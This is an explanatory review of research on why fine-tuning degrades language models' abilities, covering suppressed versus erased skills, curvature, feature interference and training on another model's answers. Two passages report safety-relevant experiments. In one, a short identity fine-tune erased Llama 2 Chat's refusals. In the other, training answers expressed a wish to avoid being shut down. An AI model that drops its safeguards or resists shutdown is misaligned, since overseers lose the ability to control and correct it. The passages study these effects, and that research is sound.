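The last column has the same weakness as accuracy among readable answers, since the questions on which a model still reasons may be the easier ones. This hardly matters for Qwen, because the fine-tuned model got 98.4% of those questions right and the original could have scored at most 1.6 points higher on them.

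Qwen lost points mostly because of unfinished responses. About 18% of its responses broke off during the reasoning and gave no usable answer. Another 22% had an empty reasoning block, and the published averages imply that more than 90% of those were correct. On this test, skipping the reasoning lowered the score far less than failing to finish it, though Qwen may have skipped it mainly on easy problems.

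Olmo stopped before finishing 55% of its responses. Almost all of these ended well before the limit of about 32,000 tokens, so a higher limit would not have helped.

The best evidence that format caused Qwen's drop comes from training runs that changed only the format. The results in the table use each model's default format for answers without reasoning, which for Qwen puts an empty reasoning block before every training answer. Qwen scored 96.3% on GSM8K when trained on the same answers without the block, and 96.5% when the block was kept but excluded from the training loss, so that the model never learned to produce it. The chemistry content was the same each time, so it cannot explain the 16-point drop.

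Missing reasoning cannot explain every loss in accuracy. When Llama-R1's training answers included the empty block, the model produced complete reasoning on every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. A 16-point fall on 256 questions is too large to be due to chance.

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) identified "format specialization" as an important cause of lost general abilities. Fine-tuning on one task tied a model to that task's answer format, usually early in training, and made it worse at learning other tasks from examples in the prompt.

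The paper's remedy, ProMoT, first trains a soft prompt to learn the format, then trains the model itself. A soft prompt is a set of adjustable numbers that the model receives along with its input. Training the prompt and the model at the same time did not bring the same benefit, and neither did adding a random soft prompt. This suggests that learning the format separately, before the model's weights changed, made the difference.

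### Bringing the ability back

If fine-tuning has only suppressed an ability, a change that teaches the model nothing new may bring it back. The simplest such change is a new prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces rather than erasing its abilities. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) cites that paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost capability.

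If a new prompt restores the score, the fine-tuned model still has the ability. The original model should also be tested with that prompt, since clearer instructions may raise its score too. If the new prompt doesn't restore the score, that is only weak evidence that the ability is lost, because a different prompt might have restored it.

The tester can also write the first words of the response and let the model continue. This prefilled opening helps show whether the problem is in how the response begins, as when a model that learned to answer safety questions with a single letter now does the same with mathematics. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a model was more likely to box its final answer when they started its response with a sentence saying it would. Because an opening can steer what follows, it must not hint at the solution.

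Supplying an opening may also not be enough to restore the reasoning. More than half of Olmo's GSM8K responses still broke off, even though its prompt template supplies the marker that begins the reasoning.

Drawing many samples for each question shows whether the model can still produce a correct answer that is no longer its most likely one. A single response is unreliable evidence of this. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions with slight randomness in its word choice, and it was consistently right or consistently wrong on fewer than half of the questions.

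However, guessing also succeeds with enough samples. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. The test is more informative when the answers are hard to guess and the original model gets the same number of samples.

Brief retraining can reveal an ability that no prompt brings out, but it may also teach the ability again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They trained a language model from scratch on statements giving the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictitious people. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and after that about 20,000 new ones.

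Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no answers to the test questions, so any correct answers had to come from facts the model still stored. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the final copy to 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting", meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

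They also ran a recovery test on a real assistant, Llama 2 7B Chat. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to zero. Training it next on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because the ten refusals were examples of the behaviour being tested. A useful control would be to give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, the recovery would be little evidence of what the assistant had retained.

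Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model, on facts about invented people and tracked 422 facts that were not in the new data. They then edited the weights without retraining, by removing the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix.

| Recall of the old facts | After 80 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 28% | 38% |
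| With the strongest direction removed | 77% | 70% |
| With a random direction of the same size removed | 28% | 38% |

Before fine-tuning, recall of the old facts was 87%. The edit used no examples of the old facts, so most of the lost facts must still have been in the weights. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the edit also cut recall of the new facts from 90% to 40%. But it did more than undo the training, because at the same level of recall on the new facts, the edited model generally remembered more old facts than the unedited model had.

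A ranking test gave similar evidence. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers came from a separate pool. Recall of the old facts fell to 12%, but for 86% of those facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in the old pool. Recall failed mostly because answers from the new pool now ranked above the correct one.

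Quick recovery suggests that the ability was suppressed, because a model normally needs much more training to learn an ability from scratch. But some of the ability may still have been lost. The final model in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues recovered to 96%, not 100%. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, the edit left a gap of 10 points after 80 steps and 17 points after 400, which fits their view that a slower, lasting loss builds up alongside the reversible one.

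Failure to recover is not proof of erasure either, since a different prompt or edit might have succeeded.

Facts about invented people are also unusually easy to test, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. Skills overlap much more, so a model that has lost some of its algebra ability might rebuild it from the arithmetic it still knows and solve new problems after a little practice. When a model damaged by off-model training regains its reasoning after further training on its own answers, the recovery may therefore combine old ability with some relearning.

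## Why can learning one small task damage other abilities?

Training on chemistry questions can change how a model does arithmetic because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. A training step that makes a chemistry answer more likely also slightly changes the model's responses to other prompts. The harm depends on both how far the weights move and in which direction.

### Slope and curvature

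Suppose a model has weights $\theta_0$ before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes them by $\delta$. If the change is small, the loss on an old task is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

The gradient $g$ is the slope of the old loss at the starting weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of that loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.

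A step of gradient descent on the new task moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the new loss. To first order, this changes the old task's loss by $-\eta\, g^\top g_{\text{new}}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the old loss. Learning the new task therefore improves performance on the old one if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite directions.

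A model trained thoroughly on the old task is near a minimum of that task's loss, where the slope is almost zero. The damage from further training then depends mostly on how sharply the loss curves in the direction the weights move. Moving them in a steeply curved direction raises the old loss a lot, while moving them in a flat direction barely changes it.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Its loss on the old task is $\frac{1}{2}(10a^2 + 0.1b^2)$, which is lowest at $a = b = 0$ and has curvature 10 along $a$ and 0.1 along $b$. The new task requires $a + b = 1$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a + b - 1)^2$. Both weights affect the new loss equally, so gradient descent from the origin raises them equally and converges to (0.5, 0.5).

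| Solution $(a, b)$ | New loss | Distance from the start | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), found by gradient descent | 0 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Both solutions fit the new task perfectly, but the one that training finds does about 25 times as much damage, even though it is closer to the starting point. Distance from the starting point can therefore be a poor guide to harm. This fits the finding by Joshi and colleagues that distance did not identify the runs with severe forgetting.

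Training stops at (0.5, 0.5) because the new loss is zero there, as it is everywhere on the line $a + b = 1$. Adding even a small multiple of the old loss would move the weights along that line to about (0.01, 0.99). A penalty on KL divergence from the original model is meant to have a similar effect.

The formula holds only near the starting weights. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how far a simpler version, without the curvature term, could predict forgetting. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned. In each run, they tracked the margin for each of 64 facts, meaning the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely alternative.

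Measuring how the margins responded to small weight changes in eight chosen directions made it possible to predict the effects of new combinations of those changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Changes in random directions barely affected the margins, which is consistent with the margins being sensitive to only a few of the many possible directions.

These predictions did not extend to forgetting over a whole run. Five forecasts that Su and Zhang preregistered failed on new data. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest they had checked. They also trained with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the kind of optimiser that most fine-tuning uses, the effects stopped being proportional to the weight change after about ten steps. The expansion explains why only some weight changes do harm, but it cannot be used to predict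 what a run of several hundred steps will damage.

### Why training does not correct the damage

In the two-weight example, the new task fixed only the sum of the weights. A small dataset likewise constrains only the answers to its own prompts. This problem is called distribution mismatch because the training prompts differ from those the model will meet later. The SFT loss does not include those later prompts, so training does not correct the damage to the model's answers to them.

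*Forgetting in Language Models* gives a simple demonstration with a transformer of 2 million parameters. The model learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. Each prompt named its task, so learning a new task did not require changing the answers to earlier ones. But the model's accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned new ones. When training also included examples of the earlier tasks, the forgetting disappeared.

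Covering everything a large model can do is much harder. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) estimates how much data it would take to include every feature at least once. A feature is a pattern the model represents internally, such as a text being in French. By the paper's formula, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens has only a 3% chance of appearing in a dataset of 30,000 tokens. A 95% chance of including that one feature would take about 3 million tokens.

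However, distribution mismatch does not explain the size of the loss. Nie and colleagues' survey training used only one kind of prompt but did little damage, and when Thede and colleagues switched to general data, forgetting did not consistently decrease. Abilities missing from the training data may decline sharply or hardly change, and the explanations below differ on why.

### Overlapping features

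Chen and colleagues propose that narrow training data merge features that the model used to keep apart. At each token, a model holds its intermediate results in a list of numbers called an activation, $h$. Each feature $i$ corresponds to a direction $f_i$ in the space of activations, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Models seem to represent far more features than an activation has numbers, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Reading off one feature therefore picks up a little of the others:

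$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, (f_i^\top f_j)$$

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other when they occur together. In varied pretraining data, any two features rarely occur together, so the overlap seldom matters. In a narrow dataset, the same few features occur together in almost every example. According to the theory, the error from their interference rises with the square of their number, and when the model lacks room to represent them separately, training can reduce that error by merging them into one direction.

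Suppose every training example is both medical and formal in tone. If the directions for these two features, $f_a$ for medical and $f_b$ for formal, start out perpendicular, training may replace them with the single direction $(f_a + f_b)/\sqrt{2}$. This loses nothing on the training data. But when the model is later given a casually worded medical question, the merged direction turns the medical signal $f_a$ into $\frac{1}{2}(f_a + f_b)$, so half of the signal now represents formality even though the question isn't formal.

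This false signal shifts the final activation by some amount $\Delta h$. If the correct next token $y$ had a lead of $M_0$ over a rival token $k$, its lead becomes

$$M = M_0 - (w_k - w_y)^\top \Delta h$$

where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the output weights of the two tokens. The answer changes when the lead falls below zero, so the theory predicts that answers with a narrow lead will fail first, especially where the rival token is linked to the merged features.

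Chen and colleagues tested the theory with a new loss that penalises changes in these leads on a set of general examples. They compared it with ordinary training on the same mixture of task data and general data. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on school mathematics, the new loss reduced the number of times a rival token newly overtook the correct one on other benchmarks from 2.32 million to 1.55 million. Average accuracy on 44 benchmarks was 68.3% with the new loss and 66.8% with ordinary training. After training on code, the averages were 66.7% and 60.8%.

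The benefit is weak evidence that features merge. A penalty on lost leads should reduce their number whatever caused them, and these counts describe the model's output, not its internal features. The counts also seem inconsistent. Rivals led in 18.57 million cases before the mathematics training. Adding the 2.32 million new cases and subtracting the 5.75 million that recovered gives 15.14 million, but the paper reports 4.37 million.

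### Running out of room

Another explanation is that the model has no space left for new information. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A small model trained on a lot of text may be close to that limit, in which case it can only learn something new by overwriting what it already stores.

The paper compares two small language models, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. Both were then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for losing their English. The first model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve only by losing some English. In a wider comparison, a strong penalty stopped small or heavily trained models from reaching the target level of Spanish, even after 100 epochs. With a weak penalty they reached it, but forgot a lot.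 These models seem to have had no equivalent of the harmless solution (0.01, 0.99).

Limited storage capacity probably does not explain large losses in a model with billions of parameters after a small fine-tuning run. Suppose 1,000 training answers have 30 tokens each, and each token carries 17 bits, enough to pick one item out of about 130,000. The answers then contain 510,000 bits in total. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits at the lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter, so even a full model would have to overwrite less than 0.004% of its capacity to store the new material.

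Capacity may matter more for the smallest released models. Qwen3-0.6B belongs to a family pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,100 for the family's 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* used models with at most 46 million parameters, so they do not show at what size between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters limited capacity stops mattering.

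### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

More pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a base model. Before this tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a single badly chosen rate does not explain the difference.

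Springer and colleagues did not see this reversal in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models had received about a seventh as many tokens per parameter, so the reversal might appear with more pretraining, but we can't confirm that from this study.

To find the cause, the team pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Noise contains no new task that could compete with the old ones, so the weights themselves had become more fragile. In the second-order expansion of the loss, the slope term averages to zero for random changes, so the average damage comes from the curvature term. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models with longer pretraining.

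Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the extra curvature comes from lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Plain gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the two-weight example, training on the old task with a learning rate above 0.2 would overshoot the minimum along $a$ by more at every step. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of steeply curved regions, and lowering it lets the model settle there.

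Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. The model's estimated curvature also stayed flat, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Forgetting after 500 steps of fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pretraining.

Rofin and colleagues tested their theory directly, and the result went against it. They continued the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The curvature followed a similar course in both runs and, if anything, decreased slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute training data distorted the result. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the small models of Springer and colleagues, which all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens. However,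 the longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of those steps is hard to separate from the effect of more tokens.

The learning rate during fine-tuning independently affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with a billion parameters each and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Models trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the base models.

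They explain this by comparing how much a single step reduces the loss on the new task with how much it changes the model's representations. If a step of length $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$, a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, only about five times as much. But the change in the representations grows roughly in proportion to the length of the step, so the longer step changes them about ten times as much. Large steps therefore change the representations more for the same reduction in loss. The two-weight example is too simple to show this, since training ends at the same weights, (0.5, 0.5), with any stable learning rate.

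These were all base models learning to follow instructions for the first time. An instruction-tuned model has completed pretraining and then been trained further, so it may be at least as fragile, but these experiments did not test that.

### Training on facts the model does not know

The content of the training examples can also make the damage worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about places. These were base models, not instruction-tuned ones, so they also had to learn how to answer a question.

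The team sorted the facts by how often the base model could complete them correctly, using 21 phrasings and ten attempts at each. They then trained separate models on facts from each group for one epoch, or 30 steps for 240 examples and 240 steps for 1,920. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B on other facts from the same ten topics.

| How often the base model already got the training facts right | Accuracy after 240 examples | Accuracy after 1,920 examples |
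|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Up to 25% of attempts | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| More than 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% |

Ye and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples regardless of how well the model already knew the training facts, but the results here show no decline for the best-known facts. In the Llama 2 models, accuracy sometimes peaked at a different number of examples. The headline drop of up to 14% comes from comparing training on 240 partly known facts with training on 1,920 unknown ones, so it combines the effects of more data and less familiar data. With unknown facts alone, accuracy dropped by 8.9 points in their main comparison and about ten points in the table.

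Unknown facts may do more harm partly because they produce larger gradients under the SFT loss. The gradient on a correct token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. If the model already gives the token a probability of 0.9, this factor is 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the factor is 0.99, so the gradient is about ten times as large.

Much of the weight change from fine-tuning did little to store the new facts. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts and reset the 20% of its weights that had changed most relative to their original size. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 45.0% to 54.8%, almost matching the model trained on 240 examples, while accuracy on the training facts fell only from 16.6% to 15.2%. Most of the knowledge that seemed lost was therefore still in the model. Resetting 60% of the weights reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

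### Where the explanations disagree

Distribution mismatch is compatible with all the other explanations. It accounts for damage going uncorrected, while the others concern how the damage arises. Curvature and feature interference can also both be right, since merging two features could be one way for a small weight change to have a large effect on an old task. The other explanations make different predictions:

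| | Full capacity | Fragile weights | Feature interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can better training avoid the loss? | No | Yes, for example with smaller steps | Yes, if it keeps the features apart |
| Which abilities suffer? | Whatever the model overwrites | Those that depend on steeply curved directions | Those that use features tied together in the new data |
| Do larger models forget less after the same pretraining? | Yes | It depends on their curvature and the learning rate | Probably, since they have more room for separate features |

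Joshi and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and batch size in a 7-billion-parameter model avoided most of the loss while achieving nearly the same gain on the new task. This suggests that a lack of spare capacity was not the main cause of the loss in that model. But in the smallest models, strong penalties preserved the old ability only by blocking the new one, as we would expect if those models had no spare capacity.

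Riemer and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models lost more capability, the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity caused the loss. Fragile weights could explain this, since models of every size were trained with the same learning rate, but they could equally explain larger models losing less. The fragile-weights explanation can't be properly tested without measuring each model's curvature.

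The data matter even when the starting weights are the same, so fragility also cannot be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues trained one model on separate sets of 1,920 facts, using the same ten topics and settings each time. Its final accuracy ranged from 45.0% to 58.8%, depending on how well it had known the facts beforehand.

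## Why does training on another model's answers hurt reasoning?

Training on another model's answers can hurt reasoning even when the answers are unrelated to the reasoning tasks being tested. A May 2026 LessWrong post on off-model SFT describes student models that became much worse at competition mathematics after training on another model's replies to everyday chat prompts.

### Chat replies that damaged mathematics

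The LessWrong team used LoRA to train student models on teacher models' replies to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The team tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a collection of Olympiad problems.

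Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but scores on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems often fell, sometimes steeply. The size of the drop depended on both the student and the teacher, and within MATH-500 it was larger on the harder problems. A test of 200 problems can miss a loss of a few points, so MMLU and IFEval scores may also have fallen slightly.

The team removed Alpaca's simple mathematics problems, in case a teacher's poor solutions had caused the damage, and trained again, but this made no difference. The two tests where scores fell are the ones that need long written reasoning, so off-model training seems to harm something a model relies on when it reasons at length. The team tested four possible explanations: a weaker teacher, improbable text, noisy weights and an unfamiliar reasoning style.

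### A weaker teacher

Qwen models got worse even after training on chat replies from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. The loss is therefore hard to explain only by students picking up a weaker teacher's level of ability from its replies and imitating it on other tasks. In a line fitted to all the results, the predicted loss reaches zero only where the teacher outscores the student by 13 points. By that estimate, a teacher of equal ability would still do substantial damage.

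Weak teachers may still do more harm than strong ones. The loss correlated with the gap in ability, mostly because the Llama models are poor at mathematics and training on their replies was especially damaging. Without the Llama models, the correlation was 0.389.

Other studies find that a better teacher does not guarantee a better student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on the target benchmark, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student. The best student scored 22.8 and had a mid-ranked teacher. The students reasoned at about the same length as their teachers, so Kimi K3's student matched its teacher's reasoning length but not its score. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared 55 pairings of teachers with base-model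 students and found that results depended heavily on how well the data suited the student.

### Improbable text

Another model often writes answers in words the student would be unlikely to use. Fitting them might require large, erratic changes to the weights. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is the usual measure of how unlikely a text is for a model. In the earlier Paris example, the three tokens had a total loss of 3.22, so the perplexity is $e^{3.22/3} \approx 2.9$, equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time.

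The LessWrong team found only a weak correlation between the perplexity of a teacher's replies and the damage from training on them. They also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher. The lists had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less damage. The team concluded that improbable text was unlikely to be the main cause, but other researchers dispute this conclusion.

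### Noisy weights

One experiment trained student models on an even mixture of their own replies and a teacher's, with a label in the system prompt marking the student's replies as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. After training, the students lost mathematical ability only in mode B. If training on another model's answers acted like random noise in the weights, the students should have got worse in both modes.

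Both modes use the same weights, so general noise cannot explain the loss in mode B. However, half of this training used the student's own replies, which may have protected mode A. Ordinary off-model training doesn't include those replies, so its effects might spread more widely.

### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The team's preferred explanation is that training on a teacher's chat replies replaces some of the student's problem-solving habits (its typical phrases, order of steps, checks and notation). Reinforcement learning made the student good at reasoning with its own habits, but the new ones carry over to mathematics, where it has had no practice with them. For example, Qwen models normally use mathematical typesetting and headings in their solutions, but they stopped after training on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely uses either in chat.

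*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how closely a student model's backtracking came to match its teacher's. Before training, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every response, about 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 0.23 in the 40,000 training examples written by Kimi K3, and 0.27 in the student's responses after SFT. The prompt asked Kimi K3 for concise, structured reasoning, so the low rate may not be that model's natural style. The experiment shows that style transfers, but not that the transfer causes a loss in other subjects.

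The LessWrong team offers five pieces of evidence for the style explanation and considers each of them weak on its own.

The team took student models that had been damaged by training on Llama 3.1 8B's replies and briefly trained each one on generic chat replies it had written before the damage. Most quickly regained their original performance. A few chat replies could hardly teach a model Olympiad mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived. The team regards this recovery as its strongest evidence.

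**Recovery with the original model's openings.** The team also gave damaged Qwen models the opening of a solution written by the undamaged version, and their scores rose as the openings got longer. Because an opening can give away part of the solution, the team gave Qwen openings to Llama models as a control. The Llama models improved much more slowly, so the hints in the openings explain only part of the Qwen models' gains.

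Training on number lists did little harm, possibly because the lists contain no reasoning style to copy.

**Training that left out the reasoning did little damage.** The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on teachers' replies with reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on. Both models lost less than student models whose visible working had taken on the teacher's style. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* need not contradict this, because Qwen3-8B's loss there came from training on an empty reasoning block.

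**Showing the style in the prompt gives some protection.** During training, the prompt included ten of the teacher's replies, which were removed for testing. The examples already make the teacher's style likely, so training does not have to change the student's default as much. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced the capability loss in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B less. Ten replies from a Qwen model, used as a control, never helped.

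### Results that fit less well

If training had only changed the student's style, repeated attempts should sometimes produce the old way of reasoning. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ solves it at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Even if damage cut $p$ from 50% to 5%, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Qwen3-30B was given up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, before and after training on Llama 3.1 8B's replies. The gap between the original and trained models narrowed with more attempts but did not close, so on some problems a correct solution had become very rare or impossible.

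Reinforcement learning should also be good at restoring a suppressed skill, since it rewards any successful attempt. It helped some damaged student models, but did not work consistently. The team suspects that better settings would have recovered more.

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest exception. After full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B's replies, it recovered only partly when trained on its own replies. In the experiment with two modes, it got worse in both. The Qwen students recovered fully, and in the two-mode experiment they got worse only in mode B, as they had with LoRA. Full fine-tuning may have damaged Llama 3.3 70B in a way that a change of style does not explain.

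In the pirate experiment described earlier, students trained on their own pirate-style replies lost little or nothing, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk. The pirate tone was unfamiliar, so if the style explanation is right, the harm must come from changes in how a model breaks down and checks a problem rather than from its tone.

### The same content, rewritten by different models

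Replies from different teachers usually differ in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy separated content from style by having different models rewrite the same answers. GPT-4.1 first answered prompts in a way that showed one of two traits, concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid being shut down. A model then rewrote each answer to make the reasons for the trait more explicit.

The student, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with LoRA for five epochs on either 2,500 animal-welfare answers (about 390 steps) or 1,362 self-preservation answers (about 210 steps). The test was GPQA Diamond (198 questions), and the scores are averages over three seeds.

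| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA after animal-welfare training | GPQA after self-preservation training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger related model | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5 | 57.1% to 60.4% across both traits | 57.1% to 60.4% across both traits |
| No training | 72.7% to 74.2% across sessions | 72.7% to 74.2% across sessions |

Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5 lowered the student's score by about 7 to 12 points more than training on rewrites by a Qwen model. The rewriter's ability does not explain the difference, since the larger Qwen model's rewrites lowered the score about as much as the student's own. The first draft does not explain it either, since GPT-4.1's rewrites still lowered the score when the student wrote the draft instead of GPT-4.1. Even the student's own rewrites lowered its score by 4 to 7 points,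 so part of the loss had a cause other than training on another model's answers.

The more damaging rewrites generally taught the trait better. On a scale from 0 to 5, the student's concern for animal welfare reached 2.03 with GPT-4.1's rewrites and 1.65 with Qwen3.6-27B's. Some of the extra capability loss may therefore come from learning the trait more thoroughly. Comparing checkpoints with equally strong traits would show how much of the loss this explains.

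The effect also did not appear on every test. For the animal-welfare students, De la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between the writers on 400 MMLU questions. On 400 MATH problems, the students lost about as much after training on their own rewrites as on GPT-4.1's. In the LessWrong experiments, however, some of the largest off-model losses were in mathematics. The writer mattered in both studies, but they differed in which kind of reasoning suffered.

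### The case for improbable text

In the rewriting experiment, the student's GPQA score fell more after training on text to which it had assigned a lower probability. This appears to contradict the weak correlation in the LessWrong post. However, De la Fuente and Conmy compared only a few writers on one student, and the writers whose text was least probable also had the least familiar style. They note that their comparison cannot separate the effect of a writer's identity from the effect of its text's improbability.

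*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) studied models that process images as well as text. Reasoning written by GPT-4o had higher perplexity and caused more forgetting than reasoning the model had produced during reinforcement learning. This comparison has the same limitation, because the source of the reasoning changed along with its perplexity.

*MixSD* (2026) bases a training method on the idea that improbable text causes forgetting. The method teaches a model new facts in words the model would be likely to use. The original model produces two candidates for each token of a training answer, one with the correct answer in its prompt and one without. The method picks the first with probability $1-\lambda$ and the second with probability $\lambda$. Both candidates for the next token then continue from the text chosen so far. A program discards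 finished answers that are wrong, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

The main experiment taught Qwen3 models facts about invented people, places and organisations. The five benchmarks are AIME 2024, MATH-500, GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU. The last column counts tokens that the original model gave a probability below 0.034%.

| Model | Training answers | New facts recalled | Five-benchmark average | Highly improbable tokens |
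|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 0% | 56.5 | |
| 1.7B | Fixed answers | 99% | 14.3 | 33.2% |
| 1.7B | Informed model only ($\lambda=0$) | 96% | 8.6 | 13.2% |
| 1.7B | Even mixture ($\lambda=0.5$) | 97% | 40.3 | 5.7% |
| 4B | None | 0% | 82.6 | |
| 4B | Fixed answers | 100% | 43.2 | 27.7% |
| 4B | Informed model only ($\lambda=0$) | 99% | 76.4 | 4.9% |
| 4B | Even mixture ($\lambda=0.5$) | 89% | 77.5 | 2.7% |
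| 8B | None | 0% | 72.2 | |
| 8B | Fixed answers | 100% | 46.1 | 41.7% |
| 8B | Informed model only ($\lambda=0$) | 100% | 66.7 | 11.8% |
| 8B | Even mixture ($\lambda=0.5$) | 97% | 72.4 | 3.5% |

The method preserves ability. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the even mixture prevented all of the average loss in ability, and the model still learned 97% of the facts. The two larger models also fit the hypothesis, since they lost less when fewer of the tokens were improbable. The smallest model does not fit it, because with $\lambda=0$ it lost more than with fixed answers, even though its share of improbable tokens fell by more than half.

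The length of the training answers is a competing explanation. The fixed answers were short statements with no reasoning, and the models copied that form. On HumanEval, 72.6% of the smallest model's responses were a short answer in a box instead of a program. After training on a larger set of facts, almost all of its errors on MMLU were short template answers or the names of invented entities. Only 0.4% were failed attempts at reasoning. Much of the loss from fixed answers therefore came from the models changing the format of their responses.

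Judging from the published counts, the even mixture also made the answers about 6 times as long for the smallest model, 40 times for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 times for the largest. The number of improbable tokens hardly changed in the smallest and largest models and quadrupled in the 4-billion-parameter model. Their share fell because the answers contained so many more probable tokens. Those extra tokens may have diluted the harmful ones, or they may have kept the models writing at length.

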